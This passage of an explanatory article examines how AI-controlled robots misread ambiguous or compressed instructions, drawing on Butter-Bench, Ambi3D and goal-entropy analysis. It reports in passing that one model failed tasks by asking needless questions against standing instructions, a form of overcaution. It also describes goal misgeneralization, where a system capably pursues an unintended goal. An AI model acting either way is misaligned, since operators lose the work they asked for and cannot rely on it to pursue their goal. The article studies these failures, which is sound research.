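# Ambiguous and compressed instructions as a cause of failure in robots controlled by AI models

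## How a robot turns an instruction into action

Robots that run on AI models take instructions in ordinary language. When a person says "bring me the mug", a model trained on text, images and recordings of robot movement converts the words into motion, so no engineer has to write a program for that task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that such broadly pretrained models have become the default for robot manipulation, which means handling objects with an arm or gripper.

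"Bring me the mug" leaves out which mug the person wants, whether to rinse it, what to do if there is still tea in it, and what the robot may push aside on the way. The instruction is what the person says or writes, the scene is what the robot observes of its surroundings when the instruction arrives, and the goal is the outcome the person wants, including any limits on how the robot gets there. An instruction seldom contains the whole goal, so the model has to supply the rest. If it does so wrongly, the robot can competently carry out a goal the person did not intend.

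### A planner that writes steps

Suppose the robot stands in an office kitchen. Two clean mugs hang on a rack, one white and one blue, and a third stands on the counter with some tea in it. In one common design, two models control the robot. A planner, which is a language model or a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images), receives the instruction and the camera image and writes a list of steps: drive to the rack, pick up the white mug, carry it to the person at the table, hold it out. A low-level controller takes one step at a time and turns it into motor commands. The planner then checks new images for signs that the step succeeded, and issues the next step or changes the plan.

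The planner must link the words "the mug" to one particular object in the picture. Roboticists call this grounding, and it applies to places and actions as well as objects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) makes grounding central to what it calls embodied reasoning, a vision-language model's ability to link objects and spatial concepts to the real world and use those links in a robot.

The successor system in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) has this two-part structure, with a planner called the orchestrator. In the paper's example, the instruction is to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the orchestrator looks up the travel itinerary and a weather forecast, then writes steps such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The user didn't mention rain or a jacket. The orchestrator added that detail in writing, so anyone can read it before the robot moves.

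### A network that goes straight to movement

The other common design has no separate planner. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and the instruction and outputs robot movements. For an arm, each output is typically a handful of numbers for how far the gripper should move and turn and whether it should open or close. The arm moves a little, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats.

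*Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues, 2026) traces these models from RT-1, an early system that took in a short run of camera images and a task description, through RT-2, which encoded robot actions as text tokens so that one network could produce both words and movements. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters trained on 970,000 demonstrations by real robots, made the approach widely available.

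Given "bring me the mug", a VLA of this kind might start moving the gripper towards the white mug without ever writing down "the white mug". Any representation of the goal is in the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. An operator cannot read those, so she learns which mug the robot is reaching for by watching where the arm goes.

A VLA's behavior also depends on an instruction's wording, not only its meaning. Moskalenko and colleagues asked crowdworkers to reword robot commands, kept only the versions that experts judged faithful to the original, and ran several VLAs on them in simulation. Success usually fell by about 20%. The most informative results come from a suite of tasks in which the objects and their layout stay the same and only the goal differs, so only the command distinguishes one task from another. In this suite, OpenVLA succeeded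 77.5% of the time with the original commands and 58.2% with the crowdworkers' rewordings. When the researchers added a true but irrelevant remark about where some other object was, such as "the bowl is in the basket", it succeeded 25.5% of the time. Each task's goal was the same under all three wordings, though the success rates don't show whether the arm went for the wrong object or just wavered.

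Some systems fall between the two designs. The VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* can write short notes to itself before it moves. In one run, a humanoid was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. In its next note, the model changed the plan to picking up the bottle with the left hand. The developers argue that such notes let people inspect the robot's plan and predict its next steps.

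### What a written plan lets someone check

A person, a rule-checking program or a second model can check a written plan before the robot moves. If the plan reads "pick up the white mug" and the operator wanted the blue one, she can stop the robot in time. If the goal is purely implicit, the mistake becomes visible only once the robot starts moving.

However, this check works only if the text is specific enough. "Pick up the mug" is a readable step, but if there are three mugs, the controller has to choose among them without information about the goal. The controller may also depart from the text, since some training data let a VLA succeed while making little use of the words it receives. Someone also has to read the text in time to intervene. A note that appears a fraction of a second before the gripper closes is mainly useful for finding out afterwards what went wrong.

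### Three failures that look alike

The operator wanted her blue mug, but the robot did not bring it to her. This could have happened in at least three ways. The robot may have pursued the wrong goal and successfully brought the white mug. It may have pursued the right goal with a plan that could not work, such as setting off for the table before picking anything up. Or the goal and plan may both have been right, but the gripper dropped the mug.

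A robot may fail to fetch the right mug because the instruction left out a detail, which a clarifying question could fix, or because its grip is weak, which calls for a better gripper. One way to tell such causes apart is to give the robot the full goal in words ("the blue mug on the left of the rack, empty, to the person at the table") and run it again. If it now succeeds, the missing detail was probably the cause. If it still fails, the fault is more likely in a later step, such as grasping.

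Published results rarely make this separation. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* sorts the failures on its long tasks by type and compares two planners driving the same VLA. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as planner, the system failed 44.5% of the time: 25.5% from planning, 13% from action, and 6% from ending a step too early or too late. With the paper's specialised planner, the total fell to 22% (9%, 9% and 4% respectively). Most of the improvement came from fewer planning failures. Action failures also fell, although the VLA had not changed, perhaps because a better-worded step is easier to carry out. But the planning category covers any wrong plan and any wrong instruction to the VLA. Misreading whose suitcase to pack and trying to fill a closed suitcase would both count as planning failures, so even this breakdown does not show how often the goal itself was wrong.

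### Why a body raises the stakes

A robot that misreads an instruction may do something it cannot undo, such as pouring someone's tea down the sink to bring a clean mug. When a language model misreads a request for a paragraph and writes a bad one, the user can ask for another.

The robot also works from a partial view, which can be misleading. In one task from *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, moving a pack of biscuits from a basket to a spot on a shelf beside a blue bowl, no single camera shows enough to tell whether the robot has succeeded. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the AI company Anthropic, experimenters told a real four-legged robot to walk to a table marked with a large blue X. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door, and the experimenters had to stop it. In another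 run, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small trash can, wrongly judged it to be to the left of the robot's path, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg and dragged the can for a couple of metres.

A closer look would often help, but a robot usually has to move to get one. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a wheeled robot drove closer to a flight of stairs to photograph it as a warning to the researchers, and went over the edge because it controlled its motion poorly.

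A planner's speed limits how closely it can supervise a robot. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time would take roughly 83 decisions a second, and current models without extended reasoning manage well under one. With a large reasoning budget, recent Claude models typically took 15 to 60 seconds a turn. A good deal can therefore happen after a planner hands over a step and before it checks again, so the most valuable time to check is before the robot moves.

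### What the tests measure

Butter-Bench, from October 2025, tests the planner in isolation. Sharrock and colleagues at the evaluation company Andon Labs used a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms, which was simple enough to work without a VLA. A language model chose among high-level actions such as driving a set distance, taking a photo, going to a point on a map or sending a message. Six models each attempted six tasks five times. For comparison, three people steered the same robot through a web interface, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the building beforehand. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs, while the people averaged 95%.

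The instructions were short, and the conditions for success were a good deal longer:

| Instruction, in brief | What counted as success | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the boxes near the exit | Drive to the exit and stop close to a box | 100% | 100% |
| Say which box has butter in it | Name the brown paper bag, which carries a label about keeping food cold | 80% | 100% |
| Bring me the butter | Notice that the person has left the desk, then ask or keep looking | 0% | 100% |
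| Deliver the butter and go back to charge | Wait until the person confirms the pickup | 20% | 67% |
| Bring the butter to the kitchen | Get there in moves of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Pass the butter | Go to the kitchen, wait for a confirmed pickup, deliver to the desk, wait for another, return and dock | 40% | 100% |

The delivery task comes closest to a case of the robot pursuing the wrong goal. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and began docking six seconds later, presumably with the butter still on the tray. It had delivered the butter only in the sense of arriving with it. The person wanted the butter in hand, but the instruction didn't say so. People also found this task harder. The paper reports their success rate as 67% in its results and 50% in its discussion of limitations, so the task itself may have been confusing.

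Much of the remaining shortfall has little to do with the meaning of the instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero on finding the butter. In the run that the paper reproduces, it had already identified the right bag in its notes, but it turned to get a better view, overshot, lost the boxes from the frame and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues scored this as a failure, but noted that gathering more information under uncertainty is generally desirable. Gemini ER 1.5, a model tuned for robotics, failed the full butter task three times because it asked too many questions, despite a standing instruction to ask only when a task required it. Scores can also overstate ability. The researchers attributed Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on the kitchen route to luck, because failed attempts let the robot drift around a corner until the kitchen came within range.

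The small sample adds to the uncertainty. Each model had thirty runs, so the top two, at 40% and 37%, were one run apart. The models are also several generations old.

Anthropic's July 2026 tests used newer language models and showed how much a score depends on the connection between model and robot. Berman and colleagues gave the models control of simulated and real robots at several levels, from setting the forces in each joint to steering a pretrained controller. When the models moved a simulated arm directly, on kitchen-style tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of attempts. The researchers then gave them a cursor to move over the gripper's camera image, so that they could query which object was at a given point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview's completion rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

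The model and the instruction, "put the plate on the stove", were the same with and without the cursor, so most of the fivefold gain must have come from something other than how the model interpreted the instruction. Berman and colleagues attribute the gain to better orientation. Some of it may come from better grounding, since the cursor also identifies objects, and grounding is closer to understanding the instruction in this scene. Even so, a low score without the cursor was poor evidence that the model had the wrong goal.

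In another test, the VLA proposed each movement and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. Every language model did far better this way than by moving the arm alone, but worse than the VLA by itself on tasks the VLA already knew. Mythos Preview fell further below the VLA's performance on those tasks than two older Claude models did, because it overrode sound proposals too often. On three new tasks that the VLA could not complete at all, Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant portion. Overriding the VLA can therefore hurt on some tasks and help on others, even if the model's understanding of what the operator wants is the same.

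In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what Google DeepMind calls its most capable VLA. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the company reports 96% success in a pilot test at two car plants, where a humanoid took metal brackets from bins and laid them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. A reasoning model followed the workflow while the action model moved the arms and hands (Infobae, *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas*, 2026), so the pilot used the planner design on a live production line. The result is impressive for planning and execution, but the robot had very little to guess because the workflow had already fixed which parts went where and in what order.

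## What makes an instruction ambiguous

An instruction is ambiguous when, in a particular scene and context, it fits two or more goals that call for different actions. "Bring me the mug" is clear in a kitchen with one mug, but in a kitchen with four it may leave the robot with no way to choose. Whether an instruction is ambiguous therefore depends on the scene and the listener as well as the wording.

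*SaaF* (2026) describes a system that finds objects in 3D scenes from text queries. It scores each query and treats those below 0.5 as ambiguous. In a scene with a tart and some green grapes, "food" scored 0.10 because both objects fit, while "fruit" scored 0.53 because only the grapes did. "Apple" is a narrower word than "fruit", but "an apple" was more ambiguous in a scene with a red apple and a green one, where it scored 0.32.

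Whether an instruction is ambiguous also depends on the listener. Someone who has lived with the speaker for years may know that she only drinks from the blue mug, so the instruction is clear to him even with four mugs on the rack. A robot on its first day has no information about her habits. After a month of breakfasts, it might assign the blue mug a high probability, but not certainty. Goal entropy captures this partial ambiguity by measuring the remaining uncertainty in bits.

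### An objection from linguistics

Linguists and philosophers of language use "ambiguous" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats ambiguity as a property of the meanings of terms, regardless of context. "Bat" is ambiguous because it can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "I will visit one of my sisters" has a single clear meaning, even if the listener can't tell which sister. On this usage, "the mug" in a kitchen with four mugs leaves out which mug is meant, but it isn't ambiguous.

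That is a fair point about words, but a robot has to work out what to do, and an ambiguous word is neither necessary nor sufficient to make that difficult. "Bring me the bat" contains an ambiguous word but causes no trouble in a garage with one baseball bat and no animals. "Bring me the mug" contains no such word but can still leave the robot unsure which mug to bring. The encyclopedia gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which doesn't specify whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. The sentence has the same meaning in a restaurant and a butcher's shop, but the place determines whether raw meat is what the customer ordered.

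Researchers who study software requirements, where a misread sentence can lead to the wrong program, also consider the reader when they define ambiguity. *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2010) treats ambiguity as a property of a text in relation to a group of readers. Yang and colleagues asked 17 computing professionals about phrases such as "security and privacy requirements". For that phrase, twelve chose one grammatical reading, one chose the other, and four called it ambiguous. Yang and colleagues call an ambiguity nocuous if readers interpret the phrase differently, and innocuous if they all interpret it the same way, however many readings the grammar allows.

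### Kinds of ambiguity in a room

Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, sort the ambiguities that a robot meets in a physical space into two classes. Referential ambiguity means that the robot can't tell which object or objects the speaker has in mind. It comes in three kinds:

- **Instance ambiguity:** the instruction names a class of object, such as "the cup", and the room contains several.
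- **Attribute ambiguity:** a subjective or relative adjective fails to single out one object, as in "the comfortable couch" or "the large chair". "The largest chair" would be fine.
- **Spatial ambiguity:** the description depends on where someone stands. The lamp "to the left of the desk" may be a different lamp for a person on the other side of the room.

An instruction has execution ambiguity when its object is clear but its verb allows actions that exclude one another. For example, "deal with the cup" could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away.

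Each kind of ambiguity takes different information to resolve. Knowing the color may be enough to identify the right cup, but the robot needs to know the speaker's viewpoint to interpret "to the left of the desk". For "the comfortable couch", the robot could measure every couch in the house and still not know which one the speaker finds comfortable. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which covers robots that answer questions about their surroundings, puts descriptions that depend on personal preference in their own category, separate from descriptions that match several objects.

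The scheme misses ambiguity in grammatical structure. One of Ding and colleagues' examples of spatial ambiguity is "move the chair near the table", where several chairs are near the table. But the sentence could also mean either moving the chair that is already near the table or moving a chair to a spot near the table. If the room had only one chair, the reference would be clear and the verb ordinary, but the robot might still move the chair in the wrong direction.

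### How well models detect it

To test whether models notice these ambiguities, Ding and colleagues built Ambi3D, a dataset that pairs 22,081 instructions with 703 scenes from ScanNet, a collection of 3D scans of indoor rooms. GPT-4o produced 8,224 of the instructions by rewording questions that people had asked about the rooms, so that "What is the tallest object on the table?" became "Please pick up the tallest object on the table". GPT-4o also wrote 7,522 deliberately ambiguous instructions from lists of the objects in each room. Human experts wrote the other 6,335, which look ambiguous but contain a detail meant to single out one object, such as "the chair by the window" in a room with many chairs.

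Three trained annotators judged each instruction independently while viewing the 3D scan, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. Of the final set, 11,601 instructions (52.5%) are ambiguous: 5,333 by instance, 2,302 by action, 2,216 by attribute and 1,750 spatially. This share doesn't show how often people give ambiguous instructions at home, because the researchers wrote many of the instructions to be ambiguous. However, they wrote only 7,522 that way, so at least 4,079 of the ambiguous instructions were not meant to be ambiguous. These make up at least 28% of the instructions that were not deliberately ambiguous. GPT-4o's rewording may have made some of them ambiguous.

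Requiring unanimity makes the labels more reliable. It also removes the instructions that people disagree about, which are probably among the hardest for a robot to judge.

Ding and colleagues then asked ten existing models whether each instruction was ambiguous, without training them on the task. Some were 3D language models, which received a representation of the whole room, and others were video language models, which received eight frames of footage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of these models and for AmbiVer, the researchers' own method.

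| Model | Overall | Instance | Attribute | Spatial | Action | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin3D | 48.5 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.8 | 27.5 | 66.7 | 48.7 | 23.3 | 78.2 |
| LLaVA-Video | 57.9 | 90.4 | 97.2 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 20.5 |
| LLaVA-3D | 64.2 | 59.6 | 95.6 | 62.9 | 91.0 | 54.3 |
| AmbiVer | 66.2 | 53.6 | 87.6 | 78.1 | 58.6 | 67.7 |

A program that called every instruction ambiguous would score 52.5%, and six of the ten existing models scored lower. Robin3D called nearly every instruction clear. LLaVA-Video caught most of the ambiguous instructions, but only because it also flagged about four in five of the clear ones. A robot that relied on Robin3D would rarely ask for clarification, while one that relied on LLaVA-Video would usually ask even when the instruction was clear. The video models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so a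 frontier planner might do better.

AmbiVer gathers evidence about the room before a model judges the instruction. A parser splits the instruction into an action, a target, attributes and spatial relations. An object detector searches about 100 video frames for anything that matches the target. Since one mug may appear in many frames, the system traces a ray from the camera through each detection and merges detections whose rays pass within 30 centimetres of each other, if their angles and sizes are also compatible. It keeps up to six objects, picks a good picture of each, and adds an overhead map of the room. An eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL then receives this evidence and the instruction, and returns a verdict, a short explanation and, optionally, a question for the operator.

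Better information about the room helped Qwen3-VL judge whether instructions were ambiguous. It scored 56.8% from video frames alone and 66.2% with AmbiVer's evidence. Without the merging step, AmbiVer's score fell to 58.6%, because it could count one object seen from two sides as two objects. Without images, its score fell to 54.0%, barely above the score for always answering "ambiguous". This is some evidence that the words alone don't determine whether an instruction is ambiguous.

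However, AmbiVer beat LLaVA-3D by only two points overall and lost to it on three of the four kinds of ambiguity. It sometimes failed to flag "bring me the cup" as ambiguous when there were several cups, and sometimes flagged "turn on the smallest monitor" when only one monitor fit the description. It also took about 7.5 seconds per instruction, which is acceptable before a robot starts moving but slow for anything that changes during the task.

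Training made a larger difference. After Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the ten existing models on most of the rooms, the models scored between 77% and 83% on the rest, where AmbiVer scored 84.8%. The researchers describe fine-tuning only for the other models, so it is unclear why AmbiVer did so much better here than on the full dataset. The fine-tuned models may have learned that verbs such as "handle" and "adjust" usually signal an ambiguous instruction. The researchers made sure that an instruction's length didn't reveal whether it was ambiguous, but they don't report results for a fine-tuned model that sees only the text, which would show how much such cues help.

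The models were also tested, without fine-tuning, on 2,079 instructions for seven scenes from another source. The best existing model averaged 64.1%, about what a program would get by calling every instruction clear. AmbiVer averaged 71.5%.

### Is possible harm part of the meaning?

Ding and colleagues define an instruction as ambiguous if missing or vague information forces a robot to rely on "hazardous guesswork" or to ask for clarification so that it can finish safely. In their motivating example, a surgeon asks a robot for "the vial" when the tray holds a harmless herbal extract and a lethal anaesthetic. If an instruction must create a hazard to be ambiguous, the same request would not be ambiguous when the tray holds two harmless extracts and the surgeon wants a particular one, even though the robot knows just as little about which vial she means.

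The labels in Ambi3D don't seem to depend on hazard either. "Adjust the pillow on the bed" is labeled ambiguous because the robot might fluff the pillow, straighten it or move it aside, and none of these is likely to hurt anyone. The labels fit better with another definition in the same paper, which doesn't mention harm. Under that definition, an instruction is clear only if it refers to one object or a fixed set of objects and its verb has no conflicting interpretations.

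Ding and colleagues included safety to filter out acceptable vagueness. Without such a filter, every instruction would be ambiguous, since "bring me the mug" doesn't specify which hand to use or how fast to drive. But the filter seems hard to apply consistently, even in their own prompts. Their prompt for generating ambiguous instructions with GPT-4o includes "clean the desk" as an example, because it could mean wiping the surface or removing clutter. Yet their prompt for detecting ambiguity with models includes "clean the table" as an example of a clear instruction.

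A simpler filter is whether the person would care. If she doesn't mind which hand the robot uses to carry the mug, using either hand achieves the same goal. Harm can still matter indirectly, since she may care which mug she gets if one has a chipped rim that could cut her lip.

Once a robot has identified several goals that fit an instruction, its next action should depend on how serious a wrong guess would be. Yang and colleagues assess certainty and consequences separately. They measure how certain a reading is by the share of readers who choose it, which was 71% for the most popular reading of "security and privacy requirements", then compare that share with a threshold that depends on how the text will be used. Requirements for a safety-critical system call for a high threshold, while a cookbook can tolerate a lower one.

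*A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* describes TRAINS-95, an early spoken-dialogue system for planning train routes. When a request was ambiguous, the system was designed to pick one interpretation and risk a mistake rather than ask for clarification. The request was still ambiguous even though the system didn't ask about it.

So possible harm should count in deciding whether to ask for clarification, but it should not be part of the definition of ambiguity. Keeping the two separate also makes failures easier to diagnose. A robot that hands over the wrong vial may have overlooked the second vial, or it may have detected both and underestimated the danger. Better perception would help in the first case but might not in the second.

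### Problems that resemble ambiguity

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) groups ambiguous instructions with false premises, impossible requests and contradictions, because a robot shouldn't simply carry out any of them. But the robot needs different things from the operator depending on the case.

In *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, Poesio reports a test from the linguist Pinkal, by which an expression is ambiguous if people perceive its possible readings as discrete and vague if they perceive a continuum. "Move the lamp a bit closer" is vague because distances form a continuum, so the robot can move the lamp ten centimetres and the person can ask for a little more. An instruction that could refer to either a blue mug or a white one is ambiguous, and the robot has no intermediate option to try.

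"Put the leftovers away" is underspecified because it leaves out whether they go in the fridge or the freezer. The omission makes the instruction ambiguous only if the person cares about the difference and nothing in the scene or context settles it. In a home with no freezer, the instruction may be clear.

"Turn off the oven" has a false premise if the oven is already off. The instruction has one goal, which is already met, so the robot only has to say so. Sometimes, however, a false premise is a sign that the speaker meant something else. Ding and colleagues imagine a kitchen where the main stove is off but a portable induction cooktop is still running in a corner. Someone who says "turn off the stove" there may well mean the cooktop.

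The instruction "Put the frying pan in the mug" is infeasible because the pan won't fit, even though the robot can identify the pan, the mug and the action. Asking the user which pan they meant would help only if there were another one small enough to fit, such as a toy.

"Bring my tea from the kitchen, but don't open the kitchen door" contains two demands that conflict if the door is shut and is the only way in. The robot could satisfy either demand alone, unlike in the frying pan example, where a single demand is already impossible.

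Conflict also differs from ambiguity. An ambiguous instruction fits more than one goal, and learning what the speaker meant rules out the others. When demands conflict, the robot may understand every word and still have no action that satisfies all of them. Someone then has to decide which demand takes priority, or a rule has to settle it in advance.

An instruction can contain both an ambiguity and a conflict. If the kitchen has a second door to the garden, she may have meant that one, in which case her demands don't conflict. It therefore makes sense for the robot to check for another reading before dropping a demand. But a robot that always prefers the reading without a conflict could wrongly reinterpret a prohibition that she meant literally.

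### Hard cases

Suppose a person asks a robot for a mug to drink from, and two identical clean white mugs hang on the rack. This fits Ding and colleagues' definition of instance ambiguity, since the instruction names a class and two members are present. But if she would be equally happy with either mug, she has only one goal, to have a clean mug, and either one satisfies it. The robot should take whichever is easier to reach.

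Poesio describes an error that helps separate this from real ambiguity. The disjunction fallacy, as he calls it, is treating "she meant P or she meant Q" as though it were "she meant P-or-Q". She meant "either one" when the mugs were identical, but with a blue mug and a white mug, she may have meant the blue one without the robot knowing it. A robot that makes this error will assume she has let it choose when it just doesn't know which mug she meant. Even mugs that look identical may not be interchangeable to her, since her sick child might have just used one of them.

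An instruction from a speaker who hasn't decided what she wants is harder to classify. Suppose she asks for "something to drink", and there is juice, water and cold tea in the fridge. If she is content to leave the choice to the robot, this is like the case of the identical mugs. But she may have no preference until she hears what is available, and then turn down the tea. In that case the robot can't infer her goal, however well it knows her, because she hasn't formed one yet. Asking her would prompt her to form one. The definition of ambiguity doesn't quite fit here, because it requires the speaker to have meant one of the candidates. It still seems reasonable to count the instruction as ambiguous if she would reject some of the drinks, since the robot can bring her the wrong one.

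The speaker and the robot may also see different objects. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (Bonial, Lukin and colleagues, 2024) studies search tasks in which a person directs a distant robot that can send photos but not live video. Human experimenters secretly controlled the robot. In one exchange, the person told it to continue down a hallway underneath an overhead light, relying on a photo taken before the robot had moved. The robot replied that no overhead light was visible from its current position and offered to send a new photo. After looking at the new photo, she gave a different instruction that used a red bucket as the landmark.

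The mismatch in that exchange was easy to notice because nothing the robot could see fitted the description. A mismatch is more dangerous when something does fit. Suppose the robot faces a counter with one mug on it, while the person in the doorway is looking at another mug on a shelf behind the robot. She says "bring me the mug". Each sees exactly one mug, so neither has any sign of a problem. Chantree (2007), in *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, calls an ambiguity unacknowledged when people read the same text differently without realising it.

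This instruction is clear if judged only by the robot's camera image, yet the robot brings the wrong mug. The context therefore has to include what the speaker can see. Someone who knew both views would recognise that the instruction could refer to either mug. Ambi3D doesn't test for this, since its annotators judged each instruction against a scan of the whole room. A robot might find the second mug by turning around, but when it already sees a suitable mug, it will turn around only if it considers that the speaker may be looking at something else.

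## Short instructions as compressed goals

A person who says "Bring me the mug" is compressing a goal that could take a page to describe. She states a small part of it and leaves the listener to reconstruct the rest. Whether that works depends on how much doubt the instruction leaves. Information theory, the mathematics of encoding and sending messages, offers a way to measure that doubt.

### Goal entropy

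The number is called entropy. Suppose a listener thinks several goals are possible and gives each a probability p. Learning that a particular goal was the right one carries −log₂ p bits of information: none if the listener was already certain of it, one bit if its probability was a half, two bits if it was a quarter. Entropy is the average of these amounts, weighted by the probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

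Goal entropy, H(g | ℓ, v), applies this formula to the probabilities of the possible goals after the listener has heard the instruction ℓ and seen the scene v. It is zero when only one goal remains. For a fixed number of goals, it is highest when all are equally likely.

Suppose four mugs hang on a rack: a small red one, a large red one, a small blue one and a large blue one. If the person is equally likely to want any of them, "the mug" leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about which one they want. "The red mug" rules out half of the mugs and leaves 1 bit, and "the small red mug" leaves 0.

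People have habits, though, so the probabilities are rarely equal. If she wants the small red mug 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, "the mug" leaves 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × (0.1 × 3.322), or about 1.36 bits, of uncertainty. A robot that always brings the small red mug will be wrong 30% of the time.

| Instruction | Equal odds: bits left | Equal odds: best guess wrong | With her habit: bits left | With her habit: best guess wrong |
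|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the mug" | 2 | 75% | 1.36 | 30% |
| "the red mug" | 1 | 50% | 0.54 | 12.5% |
| "the blue mug" | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| "the small red mug" | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

"The blue mug" behaves oddly. Compared with "the mug", it lowers the entropy from 1.36 bits to 1, but the best guess gets worse, because she has just ruled out her favorite and given the robot no way to choose between the other two. If her habit were stronger, the entropy itself would rise. With 97% on the small red mug and 1% on each of the others, "the mug" leaves only 0.24 bits, and "the blue mug" leaves 1. Averaged over everything she might say, hearing an instruction cannot increase the uncertainty, but a particular instruction can. So a robot that is deciding whether to act needs the probability of its best guess as well as the entropy. (The same arithmetic can also help it choose a question to ask.)

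Any such entropy figure depends on what counts as a separate goal. If the user values four mugs equally, bringing any of them counts as one goal, and the entropy is zero bits. Counting every path the gripper could take as a separate goal would give a huge, useless figure. The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula, and a robot has only its own. If it can't see the mug the user means, it may calculate zero bits and bring the wrong one. Entropy also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake could cause, so two equally likely vials leave one bit of uncertainty whether or not one of them is lethal.

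### Unpredictable wording

The phrase "high-entropy instruction" is ambiguous. It can mean that the instruction leaves a lot of doubt about the goal, as above, or that its wording is hard to predict. In the second sense, the entropy is over the sentences a person might say, H(ℓ), and doesn't directly measure uncertainty about what she wants. The entropy of the wording is easier to measure because a language model already assigns a probability to each next word.

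An unusually worded request can still have a clear goal. "Kindly convey to me the diminutive crimson drinking vessel" is a very improbable sentence, but in front of the rack of four mugs, its goal entropy is zero for anyone who knows the words. "Bring me the mug" is highly predictable, yet it leaves 2 bits of goal entropy. A robot that asked for clarification whenever it heard an unusual sentence would therefore question the clear request and act on the ambiguous one.

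Strange wording can still cause failures, as the crowdworkers' rewordings did in Moskalenko and colleagues' tests. The remedy for these failures is a model that handles a wider range of phrasings. Asking the operator which object she meant would not help, because her instruction already specified it.

The same confusion can arise with a model's outputs. Suppose a planner, run several times on one instruction, writes "pick up the small red mug", "take the little red mug" and "grab the small red cup". These are three different strings, so they seem to show uncertainty, but they all express the same goal. Estimating goal entropy from a model's outputs therefore requires grouping them by what the robot would end up doing.

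### Notions, expressions and what gets lost

*Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, a master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, formally explains how compression produces ambiguity. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns to pursue one goal in training but capably pursues a different one in a new setting. The thesis attributes some of it to how people specify tasks.

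In this account, a person has a notion, the task she wants done. Nobody can observe it directly, so she communicates it through an expression in some language, which may be English, a demonstration or a numerical reward. One notion can have many expressions, and one expression can fit many notions. The thesis treats both as random variables, each with its own entropy, and holds that an expression is typically a compressed version of the notion. It divides the compression into two kinds:

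- **Intrinsic compression** comes from the limits of the language. A language with no way to express negation cannot convey the absence of something.
- **Extrinsic compression** comes from outside the language, usually from the speaker's choice to be coarse. People say "go to the block" rather than describing each breath and each lift of the thigh.

The distinction is useful because the two kinds need different fixes. If a robot's control panel has a single button marked "mug", the operator cannot ask for the red one until someone gives her a richer interface. If she can speak freely and just said "the mug", she only needs to add a few words. English has intrinsic limits too. An operator can hold a finger against the side of the mug and say "about this full", which is hard to express as well in words alone.

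The thesis expresses the loss as an inequality:

H(expression) ≤ H(notion)

This inequality does not hold in general. If a person only ever wants the small red mug, the notion has an entropy of 0. If they call it "the small red mug" half the time and "the little red mug" the other half, the expression has an entropy of 1 bit. This violates the inequality, even though every listener who knows English recovers the goal perfectly.

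It can also be misleading when it holds. Suppose she wants each of the four mugs equally often and names only the color. The notion has 2 bits and the expression has 1, so the gap between the two entropies is 1 bit, which happens to equal the robot's remaining doubt. If she then switches at random between "mug" and "cup", the expression's entropy rises to 2 bits and the gap closes, as if she had started to convey the whole goal, but the robot still doesn't know whether she wants the large mug or the small one.

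What went missing is H(notion | expression), the uncertainty about the notion that remains, on average, once the listener has the expression. A standard identity shows how it relates to the inequality:

H(notion) − H(expression) = H(notion | expression) − H(expression | notion)

The last term measures how much the speaker's wording can vary for a given notion. If she has only one phrase for each thing she might want, the term is zero, the inequality is true, and the gap equals the loss. But the thesis describes a many-to-many relation between notions and expressions, so the term can be large. H(notion | expression) avoids this problem. If the listener also knows the scene, this quantity becomes goal entropy, averaged over the instructions and scenes that come up.

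The correction affects the thesis's next argument, which is that natural language compresses a task less than a reward does, because a reward is a single number while language can combine many parts, and because people are more comfortable expressing what they want in language. The thesis therefore expects a reward expression to have lower entropy than a natural-language one, and proposes natural language as the better way to specify tasks. That conclusion may well be right, but some of the extra entropy in English comes only from paraphrase, which gives the robot no extra information. The point about single numbers is also weaker than it looks, because a reward function gives a number for every situation the robot might be in, and together those numbers can distinguish a great many tasks. The hard part is writing such a function by hand, which has more to do with people's effort than with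 what a reward can express.

Improving the specification will not prevent some failures, and no measure of the instruction will reveal them. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a system may pursue an undesired goal even when its specification is correct. A robot asked for "the small red mug" may still take the blue one if it has learned to reach for whatever is nearest, even though the request may be clear to a competent listener.

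### Why leaving things out usually works

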